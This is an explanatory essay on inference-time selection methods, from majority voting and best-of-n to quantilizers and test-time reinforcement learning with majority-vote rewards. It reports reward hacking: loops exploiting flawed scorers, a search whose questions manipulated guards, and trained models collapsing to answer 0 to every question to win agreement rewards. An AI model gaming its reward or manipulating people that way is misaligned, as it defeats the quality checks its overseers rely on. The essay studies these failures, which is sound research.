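In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner (2022), another alignment researcher, argued against building systems that search for the plan with the highest evaluation. Turner reasoned that such a system has an incentive to find plans that fool the evaluator, and that no one is likely to build an evaluator without such weaknesses. People in the comments disagreed about what counts as maximizing.

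One commenter asked whether an agent that rules out most plans isn't still maximizing over the rest. Turner replied that, in his own experience, most planning sessions involve at most three plans, and most of the work goes into generating them. He thought calling this an argmax hides how it works. The commenter wasn't convinced, and pointed out that people who think this way still fall for scams and invent harmful ideologies.

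Another commenter compared human planning to an image generator guided by a classifier. The generator supplies plausible images, and the classifier nudges them toward a label. Searching for the image with the highest classifier score, without the generator, would produce meaningless noise. On this view, sampling from a conditioned model gives very different results from maximizing a score.

A third participant replied with a short derivation. Suppose a planner can choose any probability distribution $\Pi$ over outputs. It wants a high average score $u$ but pays a cost for moving away from a model $M$. With a weight $\beta$ to set the importance of the score, it maximizes

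$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}[u] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Pi \,\|\, M)$$

and the solution is

$$\Pi(y) \propto M(y)\,e^{\beta u(y)}$$

The planner ends up sampling from the original model, reweighted toward high scores. Ordinary conditioning does much the same thing, but multiplies each probability by 1 or 0. So sampling from a conditioned model is, in a sense, the solution to a maximization problem.

A commenter gave a counterexample to the apparent equivalence of the two. Suppose the task is to get GPT-3 to write an essay praising a company. One method draws five essays and keeps the one a classifier rates most positive. The other searches every possible text for the best combination of a high rating and a reasonable probability. The commenter expected the first to work well and the second to produce the word "good" 600 times.

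The answer was that the derivation doesn't use the second method. The KL term penalizes a change to a whole distribution, and no penalty on individual texts has the same effect. The participants who discussed it further agreed on the limited claim that conditioning solves a maximization problem over *distributions*, but a sample from the result doesn't maximize anything over *samples*.

The derivation also shows why the strength of the reweighting matters so much. If D scores 1 in the running example and everything else scores 0, the chance of D rises from 1% to only 2.7% with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, it rises to 99.6%, which is almost the same as an argmax. This bears on another exchange in the same comments. One reader hoped that a softer rule than argmax would avoid the problem, and another replied that the softer rule makes the same choice if the difference in scores is large enough.

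Sharpening fits the same formula. Setting $u(a) = \ln P(a)$ and $\beta = 2$ gives $P(a)^3$, rescaled, which is exactly the distribution produced by waiting for three samples to agree. The original objection is therefore right that a vote pushes toward a score, which is the logarithm of the model's own probability.

But the arguments about adversarial inputs apply only if the evaluator overrates some outputs that the model rarely produces. When the score is the model's own probability, a rare answer always has a low score.

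Best-of-n has the opposite effect to majority voting. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how returning the best of many samples makes a model's actions more powerful but less likely under its original distribution. A model that was imitating a very capable biologist might start to imitate one more capable than any who exists, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

### How far each loop moves the outputs

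KL divergence makes the comparison with best-of-n more exact. If a loop always returns the same answer $a$, the distance from the model's answer distribution is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{1}{P(a)}$$

With enough samples, a vote always returns the model's most likely answer. If that answer has probability $p$, the vote moves the distribution by $\ln(1/p)$. In the running example that is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, compared with $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats for a loop that always returns D. Always returning any other answer would move the distribution further than the vote does.

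At 100 samples, the vote has moved about 0.64 nats and can move almost no further. Best-of-100 has moved about 2.5 nats if the scorer ranks D first.

However, the smallest possible shift can still be large. If a model's most common answer has a probability of only 1%, the vote ends up 4.6 nats away, exactly as far as the loop that returns D. But if the runner-up had a probability of 0.5%, the vote would need several thousand samples to separate the two reliably.

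The effective number of answers that Bay and Yearick use, $1/\sum_a P(a)^2$, limits the shift. The sum of squares can't exceed $p$, so $\ln(1/p)$ can't exceed the logarithm of the effective number. For the median MATH-500 problem in their data, the effective number is about 13, so a vote can shift the answer distribution by at most about 2.6 nats.

The loops must therefore differ in more than how far they move the answers. A scorer that ranked A first would move them by 0.69 nats in the long run, the same as the vote. Best-of-n moves them further only when the scorer ranks a less common answer first.

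The reasoning behind an answer matters too. Suppose a voting program returns one complete sample, chosen at random from those that gave the winning answer. The total shift in its outputs splits into a part for the answer $a$ and a part for the reasoning $r$ that led to it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(r,a) \,\|\, P(r,a)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(a) \,\|\, P(a)) + \sum_a Q(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(r \mid a) \,\|\, P(r \mid a))$$

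For a vote, the last term is zero. The program compares only final answers, so the reasoning it returns is a typical example of how the model reaches that answer. After a very large vote, the output is a sample from the model conditioned on ending in A.

Best-of-n generally shifts the reasoning as well. If a scorer rewards only a confident tone, and tone is unrelated to the answer, best-of-100 leaves the answer distribution unchanged, and the whole shift of about 3.6 nats is in the wording of the reasoning. Someone who checks the answer by reading the argument for it would see text that the loop had selected for its confident tone. A vote puts no such pressure on the argument, though the typical argument may still be wrong.

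### Five tests for an inference loop

A vote is an optimizer under some of the definitions but not others, but together the definitions suggest more specific questions. The five tests below draw on the sources, though no source proposes them as a set.

| Test | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking come from outside the model's answer frequencies? | No | Yes | Yes |
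| Does more sampling lead to the score's maximum, however rare it is? | No, it leads to the most common answer | Yes, if the model can produce it in one attempt | Often, even if it is too rare for one attempt, but the search can get stuck |
| Can someone swap the score while the model stays fixed? | No, apart from the rule for what counts as a match | Yes | Yes |
| Do later samples depend on earlier scores? | No | No | Yes |
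| Does the score measure effects in the world? | No | Only with some scores | Only with some scores |

A majority vote can amplify the model's own common mistakes, while a score-driven loop can also amplify the scorer's mistakes, including those the model would rarely run into. When a loop samples toward a rare maximum, the scorer's mistakes become easier to find as the budget grows. If later samples depend on earlier scores, the loop can go beyond what the model would produce in one attempt.

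Whether a loop selects for effects in the world is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures extend to the real world. A proof checker checks only the text of a proof, but a loop that ranks headlines by clicks selects for an effect on readers, even if it is plain best-of-n.

A loop in which a model rates each of its own samples out of ten has something in common with majority voting, but it belongs with best-of-n. The ratings come from the same model as the answers, but they aren't answer frequencies, so an answer that appears once in a hundred samples can still get the top rating. In the essay experiments with GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, which shows that using a single model doesn't remove the problem.

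A program could also hold a vote on each step of a solution and have the model continue from the winning step. Later samples would then depend on earlier results, as in evolutionary search, but without an external score. If the winning step had a probability of 0.5 at each of ten stages, the finished sequence would have a probability of about one in a thousand, and the total shift would be 6.9 nats. This is a larger shift than always returning D in the running example. Each step would still be the model's most likely continuation, even though the full sequence would be improbable.

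AlphaEvolve's search on the three-guards puzzle ended with questions that manipulated the guards. The search meets all five tests if the guards count as part of the world. A majority vote on how to word the questions would not have used the guards' reactions. It could still have returned manipulative wording, but only if the model proposed that wording most often.

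## How do methods that combine votes and scores behave?

In the running example, a vote among 100 samples almost never returns the rare answer D, while best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time if the scorer ranks it first. Several methods use both vote counts and a score. How often they return D depends on how much the score influences the choice, and on whether that influence grows with the number of samples.

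### Letting a model judge agreement

An ordinary vote needs answers that match exactly. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) gets around this by asking a model to judge the agreement:

1. Draw n samples.
2. Put all of them into one prompt.
3. Ask the model which response is most consistent with the others, and return that one.

In one example from the paper, a question called for a list, and no two samples gave the same list, so a vote would have been a tie. The model picked the list whose entries appeared most often across the samples. If three samples answer "France, Italy, Spain", "France, Italy, Greece" and "France, Spain, Malta", the first should win, because each of its countries appears in at least two lists.

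The method uses no external score, but the judge may favour certain kinds of response. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) names possible bias in the judge as a drawback, along with the delay from processing a long new prompt. If the judge favours confident responses, the method becomes partly a best-of-n loop, and extra samples give it more confident responses to choose from. The prompt has to hold every sample, which limits the number of samples and therefore the size of this effect.

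A model that reads all the samples can also use a minority view. In Moghe and Chin's system for ARC-AGI-1, several agents describe the pattern they see in a puzzle, and the model that writes the program reads every description, including those that disagree with the majority. The system later tests the programs on worked examples, so a rare but correct idea can survive.

Universal self-consistency clearly meets only one of the five tests for an inference loop, the one about swapping the score, because an engineer can ask the judge for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one. Whether the ranking comes from something other than the answer frequencies depends on how faithfully the judge follows its instructions.

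### Votes with unequal weights

A weighted vote gives each sample $i$ a weight $w_i$ and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each sample's vote by the confidence of the model that generated it. A sample with confidence $c_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(c_i/T)$, where the temperature $T$ controls how much differences in confidence affect the weights.

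Suppose three samples answer 12 with confidence 0.6 each, and a fourth answers 15 with confidence 0.9. At $T = 1$, 12 gets 69% of the total weight and wins. At $T = 0.1$, the single vote for 15 gets 87% and overturns the majority. At very high temperatures, every sample gets the same weight, so the method becomes an ordinary vote. As $T$ approaches zero, the most confident sample takes all the weight, and the method becomes best-of-n with confidence as the score.

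Good weights reduce the number of samples a vote needs. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, an ordinary vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. If correct samples weigh twice as much as incorrect ones, fewer than ten are enough. This assumes the weights track correctness. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), which used a separate embedding model to weight votes among six samples, reports only small gains and attributes most of the performance to the vote itself.

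The weights can also come from a reward model. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared several selection methods with 128 samples per question. On the competition problems of MATH-500, adding up the rewards for each answer beat a plain vote by 0.7 to 3.3 points in all six combinations of model and reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same method with one of the reward models scored 36% to 55%, while a plain vote scored 76% to 79%.

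Negative rewards could produce a collapse like that. If three samples with a reward of −1 each agree on one answer and a single sample with a reward of −2 gives another, the totals are −3 and −2, so the minority answer wins even though its reward is lower. Exponential weights avoid this because they are always positive.

With many samples, the totals settle. If $\bar w(a)$ is the average weight of samples that end in $a$, the vote converges on the answer with the largest value of

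$$P(a)\,\bar w(a)$$

In the running example, D wins only if its average weight is more than 50 times A's. If the weights are simply scores of 1 for D and 0.9 for A, A wins by 0.45 to 0.01. With exponential weights, D wins once $T$ falls below about 0.026. The temperature therefore decides which answer wins in the long run, and extra samples only make that outcome more certain. (This assumes the weights can't become arbitrarily large, since one enormous weight could otherwise decide the vote.)

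The same protection against a flawed score also limits how much an accurate score can help. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that when the best answer is rare enough, a weighted vote can fall short by a fixed amount no matter how many samples it draws, even if the reward model is exactly right. For example, if A is half right with a reward of 0.5 and makes up 50% of samples, while D is correct with a reward of 1 but makes up only 1%, A wins by 0.25 to 0.01.

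### Majority-of-the-Bests

Best-of-n is itself a random procedure, and running it again on new samples can give a different answer. Rakhsha and colleagues observed that the correct answer is often the most likely result of best-of-n even when it is far from certain. Their method, Majority-of-the-Bests, looks for that most likely result:

1. Draw N samples and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
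3. Repeat the second step many times; 10,000 is usually enough.
4. Return the answer that the third step recorded most often.

The resampling reuses the original N samples, so it needs no further calls to the model.

On a true-or-false question, Majority-of-the-Bests helps when best-of-n is right more than half the time. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the scorer gives 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus random noise from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A majority vote over many samples is almost always wrong. Best-of-n levels off at about 54% accuracy as it draws more samples, because the highest-scoring of many wrong solutions also gets a lot of lucky noise. Majority-of-the-Bests is then almost always right. If the model were right only 20% of the time, best-of-n would level off at about 40%, and Majority-of-the-Bests would almost always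 be wrong.

The method is really a weighted vote in which the weights depend on rank. If a sample is $k$-th from the bottom by score, its chance of being the best in a random subset is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

At $m = 1$ all the weights are equal, so the method is a plain vote. At $m = N$ the top sample gets about 63% of the weight, so the method always returns the same answer as best-of-n. One of the paper's recommended settings is $m = \sqrt{N}$.

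With that setting and 100 samples, the running example has $m = 10$. Even if the scorer ranks D first, D wins only about 10% of the subsets, so the method almost always returns A. But $m$ grows with $N$, and D wins more than half the subsets once $m$ reaches 69. At around 4,800 samples the method is about as likely to return D as A, and at 10,000 it almost always returns D. Over-optimization therefore returns with more samples, though best-of-n reaches the same halfway point with only 69 samples. Keeping $m$ fixed at 10 would prevent this over-optimization.

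Rakhsha and colleagues tested Majority-of-the-Bests on five benchmarks with three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They report that it improved on best-of-n in 25 of the 30 setups, but their detailed results show 23 gains, 2 ties and 5 losses. None of the losses exceeded 0.9 points, and the gains on MATH-500 ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points. The method also beat a plain vote in all 30 setups. With a newer reward model, simply adding up the rewards did better than Majority-of-the-Bests in 5 of 15 further setups, so the extra complexity isn't always worthwhile.

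### Soft best-of-n and hedging

A developer can also keep the score as the only basis for choosing but pursue it less strongly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the argmax with a weighted lottery. The loop draws $n$ samples and returns sample $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives an ordinary random sample, and a very large $\beta$ gives best-of-n. As the number of samples grows with $\beta$ fixed, the outputs approach the model's own distribution reweighted by $e^{\beta s}$, rather than best-of-n. This same distribution maximizes the score minus a KL penalty.

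Suppose the scores are 1 for D, 0.9 for A and 0 for B and C. With $\beta = 10$ and a very large number of samples, the loop returns A about 95% of the time and D about 5%. With $\beta = 100$ it returns D more than 99% of the time, so how well the loop limits over-optimization depends on the choice of $\beta$.

Khalaf and colleagues call the careful choice of such a setting *hedging*. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs outputs with both a proxy score and a measure of true quality, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use every time. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer changes average true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the setting where percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the outputs the loop returns.

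HedgeTune can also set the number of samples for plain best-of-n, which would be six in the running example if A is correct and the scorer ranks D first. Drawing more brings back over-optimization, so a developer with spare compute has to leave it unused or switch to another method. The calibration also has to suit the prompts the loop will be used on, since six samples would be a poor choice for a question on which the rare answer is correct.

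Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of samples and has only one setting to tune. If the scores are evenly spread, it comes within about 0.007 nats of the ideal reweighted distribution. It still selects more strongly for high scores as the average number of samples rises.

### A penalty on rare outputs

Huang, Block and colleagues designed an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, to separate the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to return each output $y$ with probability

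$$P(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s(y) - c}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model, and the cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates $c$ from a first batch of samples. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

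The weight grows linearly with the score, while soft best-of-n's weight grows exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and a penalty of $\eta = 0.1$, an output can become at most about 11 times as likely as in a single sample. Soft best-of-n with the matching setting, $\beta = 10$, could in principle make an output 22,000 times as likely.

With the same scores as before and plenty of samples, the running example comes out as follows:

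| Penalty $\eta$ | Chance of returning A | Chance of returning D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% |

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, ignoring constant factors, the shortfall in true quality is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \eta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta}$$

where $C$ is again larger when the model rarely produces the better policy's outputs and $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error. The number of samples doesn't appear, so once there are enough of them the guarantee holds for any larger number. Quality can still slip from an early peak, but it can't fall below the guaranteed level. With the ideal penalty, $\eta = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$, the result matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee. A developer usually doesn't know $\varepsilon$ or $C$, however, so the penalty still needs tuning.

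On GSM8K with the weakest reward model tested, this algorithm's accuracy levelled off, while best-of-n's fell. Later papers propose related methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs, and accuracy keeps improving as samples increase. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a variant of best-of-n avoids reward hacking altogether but acknowledges that it may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on the distribution of the scores as well as their accuracy.

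### Quantilizers

The simplest way to cap selection is the *quantilizer*, which AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, before any of these methods. It ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their original probabilities $P(y)$. In the closed form given by *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), outputs above the cutoff have probability $P(y)/q$, those below it have probability zero, and those exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability.

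No output can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y P(y)\,c(y)$$

If a single sample from the model causes $1 of damage on average, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most $10 on average. It reaches $10 only if all the damage comes from outputs that score in the top tenth. The bound holds for every kind of damage and every scorer, so we can use it without knowing what the damage is or how the scorer goes wrong.

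A quantilizer built from a language model draws $N$ samples and returns one at random from the top $qN$. In the running example with $q = 0.1$ and D ranked first, the top tenth contains all of D's 1% and 9 percentage points of A's 50%, so the loop returns D about 10% of the time. That is close to the rate for best-of-10, but it stays at 10% with a thousand samples or a million. The bound on harm depends on $q$, so drawing more samples doesn't bring back over-optimization.

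Best-of-10 has the same cap of ten, but its average output is at the 91st percentile by score, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. The quantilizer gets the highest average score that the cap allows, but it also moves further from the model (2.3 nats, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10).

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates quantilization with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if no one can vouch for any particular apple, while a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. But the bound on harm is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the problem of where to get a trusted one. If a language model's samples cause serious harm once in a thousand runs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could cause it once in ten.

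The bound also weakens quickly when decisions build on each other. If a loop picks from the top tenth at each of ten successive steps, it can make the complete sequence $10^{10}$ times as likely as in a single run. A quantilizer inside an evolutionary search therefore limits each round but not the whole search.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a different objection. Methods of this kind rely on the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization pressure than finding the intended behaviour. But limiting an agent's planning everywhere also reduces performance a lot, so the paper argues that the approach probably isn't worthwhile. In the running example, if D is the correct answer, the quantilizer's cap means it chooses D only 10% of the time. The objection is weaker when the scorer is poor, because much of the performance a developer gives up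 was only apparent.

### Degrees or kinds?

None of these methods lets later samples depend on earlier scores, and the score measures effects in the world only if the designer chooses one that does. Someone can swap the score in all of them while leaving the model alone, though a hedged loop then needs new calibration. They differ more on the other two tests:

| Method | Does the ranking come from outside the answer frequencies? | Does more sampling lead to the score's maximum, however rare? | Do more samples bring over-optimization back? |
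|---|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency | Only through the judge's biases | Not by design | Possibly, if the judge is biased |
| Weighted vote | Partly | No, if the weights are bounded | No, but they can make a wrong winner more certain |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | Partly | Yes, if m grows with N | Yes, but much later than in best-of-n |
| Soft best-of-n | Yes | No, with β fixed | Only up to a limit set by β |
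| Hedged best-of-n | Yes | Yes, beyond the chosen n | Yes, beyond the chosen n |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Yes | No, with η fixed | Only up to a limit set by η |
| Quantilizer | Yes | No, with q fixed | Only up to a limit set by q |

Optimization pressure is a matter of degree. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes best-of-n and most alignment methods as multiplying each output's original probability by some non-decreasing function of its score. Soft best-of-n, InferenceTimePessimism and the quantilizer also fit this description. A flat function leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and steeper functions approach an argmax, with no obvious point where optimization begins.

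A plain vote can only push toward answers the model already favours. Adding an outside score to the weights lets someone direct the loop toward a new target, although a weak score may not change the winner. With weighted votes, lowering the temperature gradually increases the score's influence, but the winning answer in the running example switches abruptly from A to D.

More pressure can also cause new kinds of failure. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, which tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger. First, selection favours samples that scored well by luck. Next, raising the proxy stops improving the quality it used to accompany. Then the search reaches extreme cases where the proxy and the quality are no longer correlated. Finally, another optimizer may deliberately exploit the proxy. A test with 10 samples may reveal only the first failure, so it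 is poor evidence about a loop that will later draw 10,000, unless a fixed cap keeps the selection about as weak as it was in the test.

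## What happens when agreement between samples is used as a training reward?

None of the loops described so far changes the model. A voting program counts the answers, returns the most common one and discards the count. But a developer can also use the count for training, by rewarding the model for samples that agree with the majority. Each vote then affects the samples counted in the next vote.

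### From a vote to a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer without showing it the correct answers. For each question, it works like this:

1. Draw 64 samples from the model.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the samples and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, or 0 if it doesn't.
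4. Update the model's parameters to make the rewarded samples more likely.
5. Return to the question later with the updated model and hold a new vote.

The update compares each sample's reward with the average for that question. In the running example, A has a probability of 0.50, so about 16 of the 32 samples have the answer A and the average reward is 0.5. The update makes those 16 samples more likely and the others less likely. If all 32 samples had the answer A, every reward would equal the average and the update would do nothing.

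The table shows single-sample accuracy before and after training on each benchmark's own questions. (AIME 2024 here means the 30 problems from both of that year's papers.)

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

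Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, and it did nearly as well on MATH-500 as when they trained it on the correct answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others, so it wasn't only memorizing answers to the questions it had seen.

Part of the gain probably came from fixing bad habits. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. It failed easy problems almost as often as hard ones, so the cause was probably something other than difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged over 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems rose to 71.2%.

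Models that already follow instructions well may have less to gain. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same kind of reward on a separate set of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 76.4% to 78.2%, the same as with a standard method that used the correct answers. But bad habits can't easily explain every large gain. Zuo and colleagues also trained a version of Llama that already had extensive training in reasoning, and its AIME accuracy rose from 51.7% to 69.2%.

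### What training does to a single question

A simple model of the update multiplies the winning answer's probability by a constant and rescales:

$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{p_t(a)\,e^{\eta r_t(a)}}{\sum_b p_t(b)\,e^{\eta r_t(b)}}$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is 1 for the answer that wins the vote in round $t$ and 0 for the others, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta = 0.5$, A's share rises from 50% to 62% after one round and to 99.3% after ten, whether or not A is correct.

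Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start to 1. In practice, a vote over few samples can reward a less likely answer instead. With 16 samples, the less likely answer B beats A about 18% of the time, and each such win makes B more likely in the next round.

On a single question considered alone, training ends with the model always answering A, the answer a very large vote would have given before training. This is complete sharpening, and it can't make the model more accurate than that vote.

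Yet Zuo and colleagues found that trained models did better than the majority votes they had produced before training. On problems from the AMC, another maths contest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-sample accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its 16-sample majority-vote accuracy before training. Learning from some questions must have changed the model's most common answer to others.

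### Why wrong labels can still teach the right thing

When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the problems. They point out that a wrong label still gives the correct reward to most samples if the model's wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer has probability $p_c$ and the wrong winner has $p_m$, the share of samples with the correct reward is

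$$1 - p_c - p_m$$

For example, if the most common answer is wrong but is used as the label, and it has 17% of the samples while the correct answer has 5%, then the other 78% still get the correct reward, because they are wrong and earn nothing. In the AIME experiment, 92% of samples across all the problems got the correct reward. This figure overstates the quality of the rewards, because on every problem with a wrong label, only wrong samples earn a reward.

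If the correct answer in the running example is B, which has a probability of 0.30, only 20% of samples get the correct reward. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers can't be spread across many options, which may be one reason GPQA scores improved so little.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this more fully. Each update combines the rewards from many questions and changes parameters that all of them share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own samples account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the overall effect depends on whether the errors from many questions push the model in the same direction.

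Wilson and colleagues compared two updates computed from the same samples, one using majority-vote rewards and the other using the correct answers. On average, the two updates pointed in the same direction for all five models, within measurement error. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions in the first training batch. They estimate that the majority-vote update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those 76 questions.

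In another test, flipping about 20% of the correct rewards at random left the average direction of the update unchanged, because random errors largely cancel across questions. Errors that follow a common pattern add up. When the same share was flipped by a fixed rule that penalized the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the original and corrupted update directions fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

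### Are the gains more than sharpening?

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the correct answers. After 20 updates, they tested both versions on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training questions.

| Rewards | Gain in single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 74.7% |
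| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Training with majority-vote rewards improved single samples much more than it improved the large vote. Sharpening alone would have improved single samples and left the large vote unchanged, so most of the gain looks like sharpening. Training on the correct answers improved the vote about four times as much as training with majority-vote rewards did.

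The effect beyond sharpening appears on the hardest problems. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these, and the trained model's was correct on 13 of those 66. That is about three times the rate at which drawing new samples from the original model changes the result. Fewer than 5% of the majority answers that were correct before training became wrong.

This evidence comes from short runs of one model. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain may come from the training process rather than the vote. Still, a model can learn more from its own majority answers than the single-question proof suggests.

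### Collapse to one answer

The model uses the same parameters for every question, so bad behavior learned on one can spread to others as easily as good behavior. If the model gives the same answer to every question, all its samples agree and every one earns the full reward.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this in longer training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of maths problems and tested it on recent AIME and AMC problems. The model's accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the training sets, this peak roughly matched the best result from training on correct answers.

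On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. At the same time, agreement between samples and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. It also collapsed on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the problems.

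The runs by Wilson and colleagues may have stopped just before this point. They used 5,120 questions (20 updates of 256 each), compared with 6,400 for 400 updates of 16 each. Wilson and colleagues also report that the model's outputs became much more random after the fifteenth update, but they didn't investigate this.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, using a vote among 16 samples to set each label. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates.

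By update 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions. One was how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another was the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque $\tau_0$ and a resistance proportional to its speed. The model derived the correct expression, $\tau_0/k$, and again gave 0 as its final answer. Both samples earned the full reward because all the others had also answered 0.

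The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't predict this result, since 0 is unlikely to have been the model's most common answer to both questions before training. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to some question 40% of the time and answers 0 another 30%. If training on other questions doubles the odds of answering 0, its share here rises to 46% and the correct answer's share falls to 31%. Now 0 wins the vote on this question too, so the reward starts to reinforce it here as well. As 0 wins on more questions, training pushes the model harder towards 0 on the rest.

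### Why an ordinary vote can't be gamed

In an ordinary majority vote, the model stays fixed and the samples are independent, so even a large majority for one answer doesn't affect later samples. If a model tends to answer 0, the vote will return 0, but voting doesn't create or strengthen that tendency.

Training makes the samples respond to the count, but collapse also depends on where the labels come from:

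| Procedure | Does the model respond to the count? | Do the labels change with the model? | When does a constant answer earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | No | There are no labels | Never |
| Training on votes from a fixed copy of the model | Yes | No | Only on questions where it won the original vote |
| Training on votes from the current model | Yes | Yes | On every question, once it wins every vote |

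A developer can also use the vote count as a search score without changing the model's parameters, by trying hundreds of prompts and keeping the one that produces the most agreement. A prompt that tells the model to always answer 0 would get the top score.

### What delays or prevents collapse

Collapse seems less likely when the model trains on few questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its answers to each problem soon agreed nearly every time, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model reached full agreement on each problem before it found a shortcut that worked for all of them. With no disagreement left, the updates stopped. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small benchmarks, didn't report a collapse. In a large training set, new questions keep producing disagreement, so a general shortcut can always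 gain more reward.

Training on easier questions also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes through it. They could choose these questions without knowing the answers by picking those on which the original model's samples agreed most. Another option is to stop training early. Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when accuracy peaked, but the method was meant to work without such outside information.

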